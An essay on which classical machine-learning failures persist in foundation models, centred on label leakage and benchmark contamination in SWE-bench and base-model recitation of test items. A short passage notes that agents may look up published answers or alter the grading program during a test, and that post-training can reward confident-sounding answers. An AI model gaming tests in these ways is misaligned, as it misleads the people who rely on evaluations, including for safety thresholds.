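# Which Failures of Classical Machine Learning Persist in Foundation Models

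## Five classical failures and how to judge whether they persist

In machine learning, a program adjusts itself to examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Such a program can do well in testing and then badly in use, and over several decades researchers documented five recurring reasons: label leakage, benchmark overfitting, spurious correlations, dataset shift and feedback loops. Most of that research was on fairly small models, each built for one task. The field has since moved to foundation models, such as the language models behind chatbots. These are large models that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. Experiments are needed to determine which of the five failures persist in foundation models, and the results are easy to misread.

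### The train/test split and five ways to break it

Suppose a company building a spam filter gathers 50,000 emails, has people label each one as spam or genuine, shuffles them and trains the filter on 40,000. The other 10,000, kept out of training, are the held-out test set. The share of them that the filter sorts correctly is the company's estimate of how well it will do on future emails. Testing on the training emails would be pointless, because a program that merely stored all 40,000 with their labels would get every one right and be useless on new ones. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) calls the split the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on.

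The trick rests on some arithmetic. Suppose the n test emails are independent draws from the same distribution as future mail, meaning the same mix of senders, topics and scams in the same proportions. Suppose also that the engineers settled on the filter without looking at them. Then Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average can stray from its true value, gives

P(|test accuracy − future accuracy| > ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

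With 10,000 emails, the chance of a gap larger than 1.4 percentage points is less than 5%. If either assumption fails, the formula no longer applies, however large the test set.

Label leakage occurs when a model receives information about the right answer that it would not have in real use. For example, the mail server might move reported messages into a junk folder before the company exports them, and the export might include the folder name. The filter can then use the folder name to score close to 100% in both training and testing, but a message that has just arrived has no folder yet. When the leak consists of test questions or answers in a model's training data, researchers call it contamination.

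Overfitting to a benchmark, a shared test on which many teams compare their models, means that choices tuned to the test raise its score more than they raise the ability people wanted to measure. This can happen without a leak of that kind. If engineers try a thousand versions of the filter on the same 10,000 held-out emails and ship the one with the best score, part of its lead is luck with those particular emails. *The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) illustrates the danger with a cartoon about jelly beans, in which testing enough colours for a link with acne eventually turns one up. If the engineers had drawn up all thousand versions in advance, the damage would be modest, since the margin above would widen only from 1.4 to about 2.3 points. The risk is greater when they design each version in the light of earlier scores, because the error can then grow, in the worst case, with the square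 root of the number of attempts.

A spurious correlation can go undetected even when the training and held-out data are properly separated. Suppose every genuine email in the dataset comes from one firm, whose staff all sign off with the same legal disclaimer. The disclaimer then predicts "genuine" almost perfectly in this dataset, but not elsewhere. The spam filter may learn the rule "no disclaimer, therefore spam". A decision rule that relies on a spurious correlation in this way is called a shortcut. It also works on the held-out emails, because the genuine ones come from the same firm, but it sends a customer's genuine email from a private address to junk.

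Dataset shift is any difference between the data used to train or test a model and the data it receives in use. A spam filter trained when fake lottery wins were common may later receive fake parcel notices. A law firm's filter may be moved to a pharmacy, where real orders name the drugs that spammers advertise. Shift often exposes a shortcut, but a filter with no shortcuts can still fail on a scam unlike anything in its training set.

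In a feedback loop, a model's outputs alter the data or ratings from which it or its successor later learns. For example, the spam filter might send a genuine newsletter to junk. If nobody opens the junk folder, nobody corrects the mistake, and the next year engineers use the contents of junk folders as examples of spam. The new held-out set contains the same wrong labels, so the score can go up while the filter gets worse.

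These worries are still current. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026), a review of the evaluation literature, lists concerns about data splits that include dependencies between training and test data, mismatches with deployment, and repeated use of one test set. It suggests safeguards such as splitting by date and keeping separate data for tuning. As an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems notes, benchmarks nevertheless drove the field forward for years, and model rankings carried over between datasets even where raw scores did not.

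### What foundation models changed

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), which introduced the term, defines a foundation model as one that is trained on broad data and can be adapted to a wide range of tasks. The training is generally self-supervised, meaning that the correct answers come from the data itself. For example, a model can learn to predict the next word of a sentence without anyone labeling the text. Early foundation models include GPT-3, a language model, and CLIP, which matches images to captions.

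Developers build these models in stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns from a very large amount of general data, such as web text or captioned images. This produces a base model. A base model trained on text continues a passage fluently but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training then shapes the model's behaviour with worked examples, human ratings of its answers, or automatic rewards, such as a point for every program that passes its tests.

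The spam-filter company knew that its test emails were new to the filter because it had held them back itself. A researcher who tries public questions on someone else's language model does not know whether the questions were in its training data. Nobody has read the whole of a web-scale training set, and outsiders often cannot get even a list of its contents. Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chasing Shadows* that the published account of GPT-4's training data stops at "a variety of licensed, created, and publicly available data sources". Disclosure is not obviously improving. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual scoring of developers, reports that the average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and that companies were most opaque about training data and computing power. The 2025 edition also added new indicators and companies, so the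 two averages are not quite comparable. Web-scale data therefore undermine the assumption that the test is independent of the model. They also make it less clear what counts as dataset shift, and may well reduce the problem, because a model trained on photographs, sketches and diagrams from all over the web will encounter fewer kinds of picture that were absent from its training data.

The spam filter had one job, so its test set only had to sample one stream of future mail. A language model drafts contracts, tutors schoolchildren and repairs software, so there is no single distribution of future data for a test set to sample fairly. Developers respond by combining many benchmarks into one ranking, but these rankings can be unstable. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems essay, adding weak models to a popular multi-task benchmark can reorder the models at the top.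 A model with a high average can also fail badly on one task.

Classical machine learning also assumes that the right answers exist before the model does and don't change. For a spam filter, for example, people labeled each email as spam or genuine without reference to the filter. Post-training departs from this assumption because raters or a grading program judge outputs that the model itself produced, and the model learns to produce what they approve of. If raters like confident answers, the model learns to sound confident whether or not it is correct. The model's outputs shape the ratings, which shape its next outputs, so even the ordinary training procedure can create a feedback loop.

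Agents are models that developers equip with tools so that they can search the web, run code and take many steps towards a goal. The classical test is based on the assumption that the model receives only the question. An agent may find the published answer during the test or, if it can access the right files, alter the program that marks its work. Even a complete search of the training data would not reveal that either had happened.

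### The three verdicts

A classical failure *persists* in foundation models if the same mechanism still operates and does measurable harm. Wrong answers alone do not establish this, because they have many causes. Convincing evidence comes from an intervention. For example, to test whether a spam filter relies on a legal disclaimer, researchers can add the disclaimer to spam, remove it from genuine mail, and check whether the filter's decisions change with the disclaimer. They then have to show that the effect is large enough to matter under conditions resembling real use.

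A failure *changes form* if similar harm arrives by a new route. Evidence for this has to cover both the harm and the route. Suppose an agent scores suspiciously well on a coding test. Logs of it opening a page with the solutions, and a drop in its score when researchers block that page, would support a finding of leakage during the test. What counts as new is debatable. Evertz and colleagues class model collapse, the loss of accuracy and variety when successive models train on their predecessors' output, as an entirely new pitfall. They class data leakage and spurious correlations as familiar pitfalls that intensify. By the definition of a feedback loop, however, model collapse is an old failure arriving by a new route. The label affects whether researchers look for remedies in the older literature.

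*Disappears* is the hardest verdict to justify. It requires little or no harm on a test that could detect it, and many tests could not. The same test should catch the failure in an older model or in one where researchers planted it on purpose, and its answers should not be in the training data. The test also needs enough trials. When a model makes no errors in n independent trials, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n at the usual 95% confidence. A hundred trials without an error are therefore compatible with a failure rate of 3%, which would mean 30,000 mistakes a day for a filter handling a million emails daily.

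### Repeating an old experiment on a new model

The easiest check is to run the old test on the new model. If this year's spam filter still junks the legitimate emails that fooled a filter from 2010, something is still wrong. A good result is much weaker evidence, because the old emails have been online for years and may be in the training data.

Rebuilding the test from scratch avoids scoring a model on examples it saw in training. Researchers collect new emails using the original procedure, after the model's training has ended, and compare the scores. The new set may happen to be harder or easier than the old one, so a drop in the score has at least two possible explanations. A more ambitious approach is to repeat the design in a new setting. For example, researchers could test a chatbot that screens job applications by planting a cue that predicts the answer and then removing it. This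 tests whether the mechanism is general, whereas a rebuilt test checks whether one particular result was sound.

The literature has no settled names for these distinctions. Desai, Abdelhamid and Padalkar (2024), in *What is Reproducibility in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research?*, cite a survey at a parallel-computing conference in which only 32% of respondents said they could tell repeatability, reproducibility and replicability apart. In their scheme, a direct replication keeps the hypothesis and design but varies the implementation, for instance by using new data, which roughly fits a rebuilt test. A conceptual replication tests the same hypothesis with a different experimental approach, and a change of setting is closer to this. *The role of replication studies in ecology* treats direct and conceptual replication as the ends of a noisy continuum, which seems right for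 machine learning too.

Researchers disagree about how much weight conceptual replication deserves. Desai and colleagues rank it highest and hold that its findings should generally prevail when studies conflict. One reason to value it, given in *Reproducibility in Machine Learning for Health* (2019), is that a result that fails under conceptually identical conditions may depend on unobserved features of how the data arose, which will not recur in deployment. Nosek and Errington are more sceptical in *What is replication?* (2020). They count a study as a replication only if a positive outcome would raise confidence in the original claim *and* a negative one would lower it. Many so-called conceptual replications fail the second condition, because researchers explain away a negative outcome as a limit on where the claim applies.

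Sometimes a replication does fail because the conditions differed. Nosek and Errington recall Otto Loewi's experiment on frogs, which suggested that nerves signal by chemical means. Later attempts, including Loewi's own, failed until physiologists realised that the original frogs were winter frogs and that the hearts of summer frogs are much less suited to showing the effect. For failures of foundation models, the ranking by Desai and colleagues therefore holds up best for positive results. If an error recurs in a very different setting, that is strong evidence that it persists, but if it doesn't, the new setting may only be less suited to showing it.

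### Comparing models that differ in everything

Comparing an old model with a new one raises a further difficulty, because hardly anything about the new one stayed the same. It is usually larger, its training data are different and more recent, and the test has been public for longer. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, treat this as a problem of cause and effect. The quantity a researcher wants is

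τ = E[y(a) | ψ] − E[y(∅) | ψ]

where ψ is the training recipe (data, architecture, settings), a is one change to it, ∅ is no change, and y is an outcome such as the error rate. In words, it is the average outcome with the change minus the average outcome without it, all else equal. Measuring τ directly at full scale would mean training a frontier model at least twice, at prohibitive cost, so researchers often compare models that already exist. Calendar time then gets in the way. Newer model families reach a given benchmark score with much less computation, and better architecture might be the reason. But developers also appear to have tuned their training data more and more towards benchmark tasks over the same years, and the scores alone cannot separate the two.

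An error that vanished between 2020 and 2026 may have done so for several reasons. Larger models may no longer take the shortcut that caused it, or the training data may now contain enough counterexamples to break the shortcut. The training data may also contain the test itself, in which case models may still take the shortcut on unfamiliar inputs.

One way to correct for unequal preparation is to fine-tune every model (train it briefly again) on the same task-specific data before comparing them. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems essay recommends this because a worse model may score higher simply from having had more training for the test. König and colleagues call the strategy powerful but object that it measures how readily a model adapts to the test rather than what the model gained from pretraining.

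Fine-tuning also misleads when researchers use it as a substitute for pretraining. To study memorisation cheaply, they often fine-tune a model on the same documents several times, whereas in single-pass pretraining a model sees each document once and typically forgets the early ones. König and colleagues argue that these fine-tuning experiments tend to overestimate how vulnerable a model is to attacks that extract private training data. The same caution presumably applies to experiments that plant test answers by fine-tuning.

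A sound result may apply only to the models and settings tested. Conclusions about which training data help can reverse when other settings change, and König and colleagues warn that pooling many model families averages over such differences. Evertz and colleagues reviewed 72 papers on language models and security from leading conferences in 2023 and 2024, and found that more than a fifth drew conclusions about some models from others that did not represent them. They write that a claim about one model size or family generally cannot be extended to another without an experiment. A model's name may not be enough to identify it, either. "ChatGPT" has covered several versions with different architectures and sizes, so a verdict on it without a version or date may describe a model that nobody can test again.

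## Label leakage from patient records to SWE-bench Verified

Label leakage was already a known problem in data-mining competitions in the 2000s. For the 2008 KDD Cup, an annual contest, Siemens supplied mammography data on 1,712 patients, 118 of whom had cancer. Its software had marked 102,294 suspicious spots on their images and described each one with 117 unexplained numbers. Contestants also received similar data on a second group of patients, without the diagnoses. They had to rank the spots by how likely each was to be cancerous and list as many healthy patients as they could. A list was disqualified if it included any patient with cancer.

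### Patient numbers that predicted cancer

The winners, a team from IBM and Tel Aviv University, found that patients' ID numbers, which should have been meaningless, predicted cancer. Perlich, Melville and colleagues (2008), in *Breast Cancer Identification*, report that 36% of the 254 patients with numbers below 20,000 had cancer, against 1% of the 414 with numbers between 100,000 and 500,000. A third group of 1,044 patients had numbers above 4,000,000. In that group, all 18 patients with cancer had numbers below 4,870,000, as did only three healthy patients. The pattern held in the test data too. The organisers later explained that they had combined data from different periods to get more cancer cases, and the numbers evidently reflected which batch a patient came from.

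The leak helped only slightly with ranking the spots, but it greatly improved the list of healthy patients. When the team ranked the training patients from safest to riskiest without the patient ID, the first sick patient appeared within about 200 places. With the ID, the first appeared at around 1,100. The team submitted a list of 1,020 patients and won. A model that cleared people this way could lead a clinic that numbers its patients differently to send sick patients home.

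Deleting the ID column would not have removed the leak, because the image measurements also partly revealed a patient's ID group. Perlich and colleagues trained a model to predict the group from the 117 measurements alone, using only healthy spots so that signs of cancer could not reveal it. The model's area under the ROC curve (AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) was 0.865 for the group with the lowest ID numbers and 0.75 for the group with the highest. Any reasonable model could therefore roughly infer a patient's group, and with it the group's cancer rate. The team concluded that every contestant had probably benefited from the leak without knowing it.

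### What counts as a leak

Two of the winners, Saharon Rosset and Claudia Perlich, later worked with Shachar Kaufman on a general theory of leakage, first presented in 2011. The journal version, *Leakage in data mining* (2012), defines leaked information as information that "should not be legitimately available to mine from". Whether an input is legitimate depends on how people will use the model. Rosset, Perlich and colleagues argue in *Medical Data Mining* (2009) that even a patient ID could be legitimate if it happened to mark a region with a high cancer rate. The ID is not legitimate if patients ended up in a group because they had cancer, as seems to have happened in the KDD Cup.

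When a model makes a prediction at time t about an outcome that becomes known later, Rosset and colleagues require every input value to be as it stood at time t, both in training and in use. This rule is hard to follow. When IBM wanted to predict which companies would buy its products, the team had sales records up to the end of 2006 but could read the companies' websites only in their current form. Some of the sites mentioned WebSphere, an IBM product, presumably because the company had already bought it. The team deleted the product names by hand but acknowledged that subtler traces might remain.

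Leakage also occurred well beyond competitions. In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) collected 22 papers that documented errors in 17 scientific fields and together identified 294 affected studies. They treat the total as a lower bound, partly because most of the reviewers had read only the published papers, not the code.

They sort the errors into eight types. Four come from failing to keep training and test data apart: having no test set, processing both sets together (for instance, filling in missing values from the combined data), using the test set to choose input features, and leaving duplicates in both sets. The fifth is using an illegitimate feature, such as a prescription for blood-pressure drugs in a model meant to predict high blood pressure. In the other three, the test set does not match the scientific claim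 because it contains data older than the training data, shares patients or other units with the training data, or is a biased sample. Earlier writers did not count biased samples as leakage, so the total may partly reflect a broad definition.

Kapoor and Narayanan also checked whether the errors changed any conclusions. They examined 12 papers on predicting civil wars whose authors shared complete code and data. Four contained leaks, and these were the only four whose authors claimed that complex machine-learning models beat logistic regression, a much older statistical method. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the advantage disappeared in three of the papers and shrank from 0.14 to 0.01 in AUC in the fourth.

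### How a GitHub issue becomes a test question

SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether a language model can repair real software. Its 2,294 tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a website where users report bugs as "issues" and programmers propose changes as "pull requests". According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), each task starts with an issue that somebody has already fixed. The model receives the text of the issue and the project's code from before the fix, and has to write its own change. That change must pass two sets of tests that the model never sees. One set fails on the old code and passes once the bug is fixed. The other passes both before and after the fix, and checks that the change has not broken anything else. The human programmer's fix, known as the gold patch, serves as the reference answer.

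Many of the original SWE-bench tasks were unfair or impossible, so in 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them. Three engineers reviewed each task, and OpenAI kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified, which became the usual measure of progress in AI coding. Ganhotra (2026) writes in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that the benchmark's scores regularly appear in launch posts, sales decks and executive briefings.

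The answers get into training data because developers train models on public code. They prefer recent copies, since a model trained on old code recommends functions that no longer exist. In *BenchChecker*, Wu, He and colleagues (2026) examined six bug-fixing benchmarks and found that more than 85% of the projects behind them appear in The Stack v2, the largest public collection of code for training. More than half of the fixes were still present in the projects' code. A model may therefore have been trained on the fixed version of a project it is tested on. IBM's snapshots of company websites broke the rule about time in much the same way. Removing copies of the benchmark from the training data would not remove the answers, because each fix is part of the project's own code and often appears in its release notes.

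### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

By February 2026, the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI investigated whether the remaining failures were caused by the models or by flawed tasks. It examined the 138 tasks (27.6% of the set) that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they flagged. The reviewers found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

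In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too narrow, meaning they required details that were not in the issue. For example, one task is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which is not named in the issue, so a correct repair fails if its author chose another name. In a further 18.8%, the tests were too wide. For example, a task from the mathematics library SymPy describes one bug, but its tests come from a pull request that fixed three. The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

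Nevertheless, GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One came from Django, a popular framework for building websites. The task's tests require a new parameter, `edit_only`, which the issue does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 added it after writing in its reasoning that Django had introduced such a parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2, information that the task did not contain.

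OpenAI then looked for leakage across the whole benchmark. GPT-5 received each task's ID, description, gold patch and tests, and had 15 turns to elicit details from GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. It could rewrite its prompts and supply the opening words of the answer. A judge model graded how much new, task-specific information each reply contained. A second judge checked the strongest cases to confirm that GPT-5 had not revealed too much, and OpenAI staff reviewed the published transcripts. All three models reproduced parts of a gold patch or task description for at least some tasks. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same.

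### How unfair tests reward leakage

A leaked answer is worth most on a task that skill alone cannot solve. Suppose that a share f of the tasks have unstated requirements, that a model solves a share c of the sound tasks, and that it passes a share r of the unfair ones because it remembers the missing detail. Its score is then

S = (1 − f)c + fr

If only these 82 tasks are flawed, f is 82/500, or 16.4%. Suppose two models are equally good at repairing software, and each solves 90% of the sound tasks. If one remembers nothing and passes none of the flawed tasks, while the other remembers enough to pass 38% of them, they score 75.2% and 81.5%. The gap is about as large as the six-month gain that prompted the audit. Recall could in principle explain that entire gain, though OpenAI's evidence does not establish that it did.

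The effect also grows as models improve. Once every leading model solves nearly all the sound tasks, most of the remaining differences between them come from the unfair ones. Leakage also hides the unfairness, because an unfair task that would attract attention if no model passed it looks merely difficult when some do.

### How much of the score is recall?

OpenAI's 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 often failed. Tests that reject correct answers cause failures, so the other 362 tasks are probably sounder. If they were all fine, the rate for the full benchmark would be 16.4%. That is still above the research group Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 5–10%, reported on its page *SWE-bench Verified*, which now labels the benchmark "Flawed". An audit of failures will also hardly ever find tests that are too lenient, because those tests let wrong answers pass.

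The probing has a similar weakness. GPT-5 could see the gold patch and had 15 chances to give hints, and the safeguard against hints was another model's judgment. OpenAI published striking examples but not the share of tasks on which each model showed strong signs of recall. It also didn't report running the same procedure on tasks too new for any of the models to have seen, which would have shown how often the method detects recall where there is none.

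The examples vary in strength. Claude Opus 4.5 recited a comment and several lines of code from the astronomy library Astropy word for word. But the gold patch deletes those lines, so they were already in the old code that every model receives in the test. Reciting them shows that Opus had memorized code from the project, but is weaker evidence that it had memorized the fix. Gemini's case is more persuasive as evidence of exposure, since it produced the task's content and the corrected code from little more than an ID. However, the task text it recited already contains the correction, so remembering the patch would have given it little advantage. The `edit_only` case is the most convincing, because the model remembered something that it needed and could not have read in the question.

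A model may remember a fix it could also have worked out, so even a complete list of remembered fixes would not show how much the score depends on them. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured both memory and its effect. First, experts revealed each issue to a model piece by piece, without any code, and noted whether it produced specific details they had not yet shown it. Each model did so on more than 65% of tasks, and on more than 18% it recalled part of the patch or the tests.

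The lower figure is more informative because the higher one includes tasks on which a model only named the right file or function, which models are often good at guessing. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites an experiment by Liang and colleagues in which models recalled file paths up to 76% of the time, and up to 53% of the time for files from outside the benchmark.

Chen and colleagues then disguised the projects. They reworded the issues, renamed files and functions (Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`), reordered the code and rewrote the parts near the bug. They ran tests to confirm that the program still behaved as before and still had the bug. Scores on SWE-bench Verified fell by between 6.0 and 14.4 percentage points across four models, and renaming lowered them most. To test whether the disguise had simply made the code harder to read, they applied it to tasks created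 after the models' release. The success rate held up, although the models needed more steps.

A verdict requires this kind of intervention, but its result is ambiguous. A model may do worse when `QuerySet` is given a strange name because it can no longer use a memorized fix, or only because it can no longer use its general knowledge of Django. That general knowledge is legitimate by Kaufman's definition, since a programmer who uses Django at work would want a model to have it. The newer tasks also came from a different benchmark, SWE-rebench, and may involve projects unfamiliar to the models. The drop of 6.0 to 14.4 points is therefore better read as the benefit of general familiarity than of leaked answers.

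Wu and colleagues tried to identify the leaked answers. They gave a model the beginnings of code snippets that recur within one project but are rare elsewhere and hard to guess. If it completed enough of them exactly, they inferred that the project was in its training data. They then checked whether the fix was still in the project's code at the model's training cutoff. On three open models whose training data they knew, the method had an AUC of about 0.9. When they removed the contaminated tasks from the leaderboard, the top ten entries' success rates on tasks rated at one to four hours of work fell by more than 20% in relative terms, equivalent to a drop from 50% to below 40%.

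Wu and colleagues found that removing contaminated tasks cut scores by 40% for systems from 2023 but by only 5% for those from 2025, and they attribute the smaller drop to better generalisation in the newer models. These results are harder to reconcile with OpenAI's view that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflect exposure to it.

Both could be right. A strong model can solve most sound tasks without relying on memory, so memory may now matter mainly on the unfair ones, where it adds the last few points to the score. The 5% could also be too low, because the method counts a fix as clean if programmers later rewrote it, even though a model may have read about it in release notes or an older copy of the code. Differences in difficulty between the removed and remaining tasks could distort the figure in either direction.

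*Can Old Tests Do New Tricks for Resolving SWE Issues?* (2025) cites the original SWE-bench paper's claim that difficulty does not depend on when programmers resolved an issue. This is weaker evidence than it seems that contamination matters little. Comparing issues by date is useful only if some of them are newer than the model's training data, and a benchmark from 2023 has no such issues for a model trained in 2025 or 2026.

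Another approach is to compare a model's successful patches with the gold patches. *SWE Atlas* (2026), which introduces a newer coding benchmark, reports little similarity on its own tasks as evidence that models are not copying. This is reasonable evidence against word-for-word copying, but the comparison would not detect a model that remembers one parameter name and writes everything else itself, which is how GPT-5.2 passed the Django task.

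### The replacement was flawed too

In February 2026 OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer and more realistic tasks. OpenAI had found fewer and milder signs of leakage in it than in SWE-bench Verified, and no model could produce a complete gold patch word for word. OpenAI later audited SWE-bench Pro too, in July 2026 by Ganhotra's account, and withdrew its recommendation as a result. By then the best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

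OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a broader search than the first audit. An automated filter examined the instructions, tests and model attempts and flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated each one, and a researcher, who made the final decision, judged 200 (27.4% of the public set) to be broken. In a separate review, five engineers examined each flagged task and found 249 (34.1%) broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. The faults included the overly strict tests and missing requirements seen in the first audit, as well as misleading instructions and tests so lenient that incomplete repairs pass.

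The top score of 80.3% means 587 passes. If 200 tasks are broken, only 531 are sound, so at least 56 of the passes came from broken tasks. Lenient tests can explain some of these, but the agents' review found such tests in only 4.1% of the benchmark, about 30 tasks. That leaves at least 26 passes on tasks broken in some other way. The same calculation with the engineers' counts gives at least 36. Either a model can solve many "broken" tasks by guessing the unstated requirement, or some models had already been exposed to it. Ganhotra points out that OpenAI did not publish its label for each task, so outsiders cannot determine which explanation is right.

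Developers have acknowledged the risk in their announcements. Ganhotra quotes a note beside the SWE-bench Pro score in OpenAI's April 2026 launch of GPT-5.5: "labs have noted evidence of memorization". According to *SWE Atlas*, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, it screened SWE-bench Verified, Pro and a multilingual version for signs of memorisation and left the flagged tasks out of its headline figures.

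### Why leakage persists, and what a safety threshold needs

Leakage persists in foundation models. Training data that contain a test's answers, recorded after the point in time the test is meant to simulate, would fit two of Kapoor and Narayanan's existing categories, duplicates and data from the future. The harm is measurable, but its size is uncertain. It may be only a few per cent for recent models on fair tasks, and it is probably larger on unfair ones. Leaks are now harder to find. Perlich and her colleagues found theirs by plotting a column of numbers, but outsiders can't do the same when a developer keeps its training data secret.

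These scores matter for safety because developers use them to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI lists decisions under its Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, among its reasons for needing accurate evaluations. Suppose a company promises extra safeguards once a model passes 85% on SWE-bench Verified. Leakage would raise the score and trigger the safeguards early, which is burdensome but fairly safe. Unfair tests are more dangerous here because they could prevent the safeguards from being triggered at all. If the 82 flawed tasks are impossible without inside knowledge, a model with perfect skill and no leaked answers scores only 83.6%. Leakage is the greater danger when a high score is reassuring, such as on a test of how well a model spots sabotaged code, because it creates false confidence.

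A threshold of either kind therefore needs a reviewed benchmark. Engineers should check the tasks that models pass as well as those they fail, since overly lenient tests show up only among the passes. The developer should then report a second score on private tasks or tasks written after the model's training ended. Any leakage probe should be run on those tasks too, to measure its false-alarm rate. Ganhotra asks for much the same in what he calls an audit trail, which would also list the hidden requirements that the tests assume. Clean subsets tend to be small, however, which makes their scores less precise. A score of 80% on 100 tasks has a margin of error of about 8 points either way, so a cautious company would treat a score within that margin of the threshold as having crossed it.

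OpenAI recommends private tasks because developers cannot train models on unpublished material, but outsiders cannot check those tasks either. Ganhotra cites GPT-5.5's score of 73.1% on an internal OpenAI benchmark whose contents and vetting the company did not disclose. Kapoor and Narayanan faced a similar problem in science. They propose a 21-question form on which researchers must argue that their results are free of leakage, but they admit that nobody can verify the answers without the code and data. If a safety decision depends on a private test, somebody outside the company should be able to inspect the tasks.

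## Test answers recited by base models or found during the test

OpenAI's probe of SWE-bench Verified left some doubt because the model asking the questions could see the answers and might have revealed some of them. A base model allows a cleaner check because it continues whatever text it receives. If it produces long passages from a test that were not in its prompt, those passages almost certainly came from its training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, November 2026) used this behaviour to audit four public base models on 20 benchmarks.

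### Letting the model write past its answer

Researchers usually test a base model by giving it a few solved examples, which establish the format, and then a new question. A stop rule ends the output after the answer, but Qin and colleagues switched it off. Without the rule, a base model keeps writing and answering questions in the same format. It makes up some of these questions, but others come from the test set. After answering one item from OpenBookQA, a test of elementary science, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote 15 more, with options and answers. Fourteen of them matched the test set completely and appeared in the same order.

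An item counted as leaked only if the model reproduced the whole question, all its options or accompanying text, and the reference answer. The team ignored differences in capitalization and spacing but accepted no paraphrases. For HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, the model had to write the benchmark's own solution, and a different working program did not count. The prompt contained no part of the target, whereas some older checks supply the first half of a question and see whether the model completes it, which leaves room for a good guess. Guessing is also unlikely to explain why both ERNIE and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Base copied the misspelling "examble" from one HumanEval problem.

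By this rule, ERNIE recited 96.3% of HumanEval and MiMo 73.8%, compared with 9.1% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base and 6.7% for Tencent's Hy3-preview-Base. ERNIE also recited 85.4% of OpenBookQA, 80.1% of GSM8K (school arithmetic) and 34.6% of GPQA-Main (graduate-level science). DeepSeek recited 0.8% of GSM8K and none of OpenBookQA or GPQA-Main.

The leak must have occurred in pretraining, because the released model had no later training, according to Baidu's *ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base* (2026). It was pretrained on 33.5 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The model produced the test items in order, so the data probably included whole test files and not just scattered quotations. These files may have been included by accident, since copies of new benchmarks quickly spread through code repositories, forums and derivative datasets (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should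 Be Contamination-Resistant*, 2026).

The strict rule misses some leaks. HumanEval+ has the same questions as HumanEval but more tests, and its reference solutions can differ. ERNIE recited 98.8% of the HumanEval+ questions, but its strict rate was only 6.1%. DeepSeek recited 22% of HumanEval's questions in full, more than twice its strict rate, so it had probably seen some of the benchmark too. A model with a rate of zero may still have seen the benchmark, since the rate counts only what this probe drew out.

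The rule gives false alarms on WinoGrande, which consists of twin sentences that differ by one word and have opposite answers, so a model that sees one twin can write the other. The rule flagged between 12.6% and 14.4% of the benchmark as leaked for each of the four models, and Qin and colleagues warn against treating those matches as evidence of leakage.

### What the Anti-Hack score bounds

To measure how much the leaks could be worth, the team marked every leaked item wrong and kept the number of items the same. If a model earns credit sᵢ (between 0 and 1) on item i, and L is the set of leaked items among n, then

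Anti-Hack score = (1/n) Σ sᵢ, summed over the items not in L

ERNIE scored 100% on HumanEval, and 158 of the 164 problems leaked. It keeps credit for the other six, and 6/164 is 3.66%.

The calculation assumes that ERNIE would have failed every problem it recited, including the easy ones, so it does not show that ERNIE can solve only 4% of simple Python problems. Recall could account for anywhere from none to all of the 96.34 points that the adjustment removes. On OpenBookQA, the same adjustment cuts ERNIE's score from 98.6 to 14.2. DeepSeek and Hy3, which recited none of that test, scored 95.8 and 94.8, so ERNIE would probably have scored in the nineties even if it had never seen the test.

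| Base model | HumanEval leaked | Average, 20 benchmarks | Anti-Hack average | Average, 12 benchmarks with little sign of leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 85.2 | 68.6 | 84.0 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 80.0 | 75.0 | 81.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 79.9 | 78.6 | 80.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 78.0 | 76.5 | 79.9 |

The adjustment moves ERNIE from first place to last. This matters commercially because Baidu compared the model with the same three rivals at launch and claimed the lead, according to *280B总参数、14B激活！百度开源文心5.5 Flash Base，拿下同尺寸SOTA* (2026), a launch article by the Chinese technology outlet 智东西.

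But the new ranking depends on the worst-case assumption. ERNIE would still be first if a third of every model's credit on leaked items came from recall, and last if half did. The table's final column averages the 12 benchmarks with less than 5% leakage for ERNIE, including WinoGrande because its matches are an artefact. ERNIE leads there too, by 3.1 points instead of 5.2. Some of those 12 may contain leaks that the probe missed, but the audit's numbers don't show that ERNIE is the weakest of the four. The WinoGrande artefact also accounts for about a third of the small losses of DeepSeek and Hy3, which makes those two look slightly more contaminated than they are.

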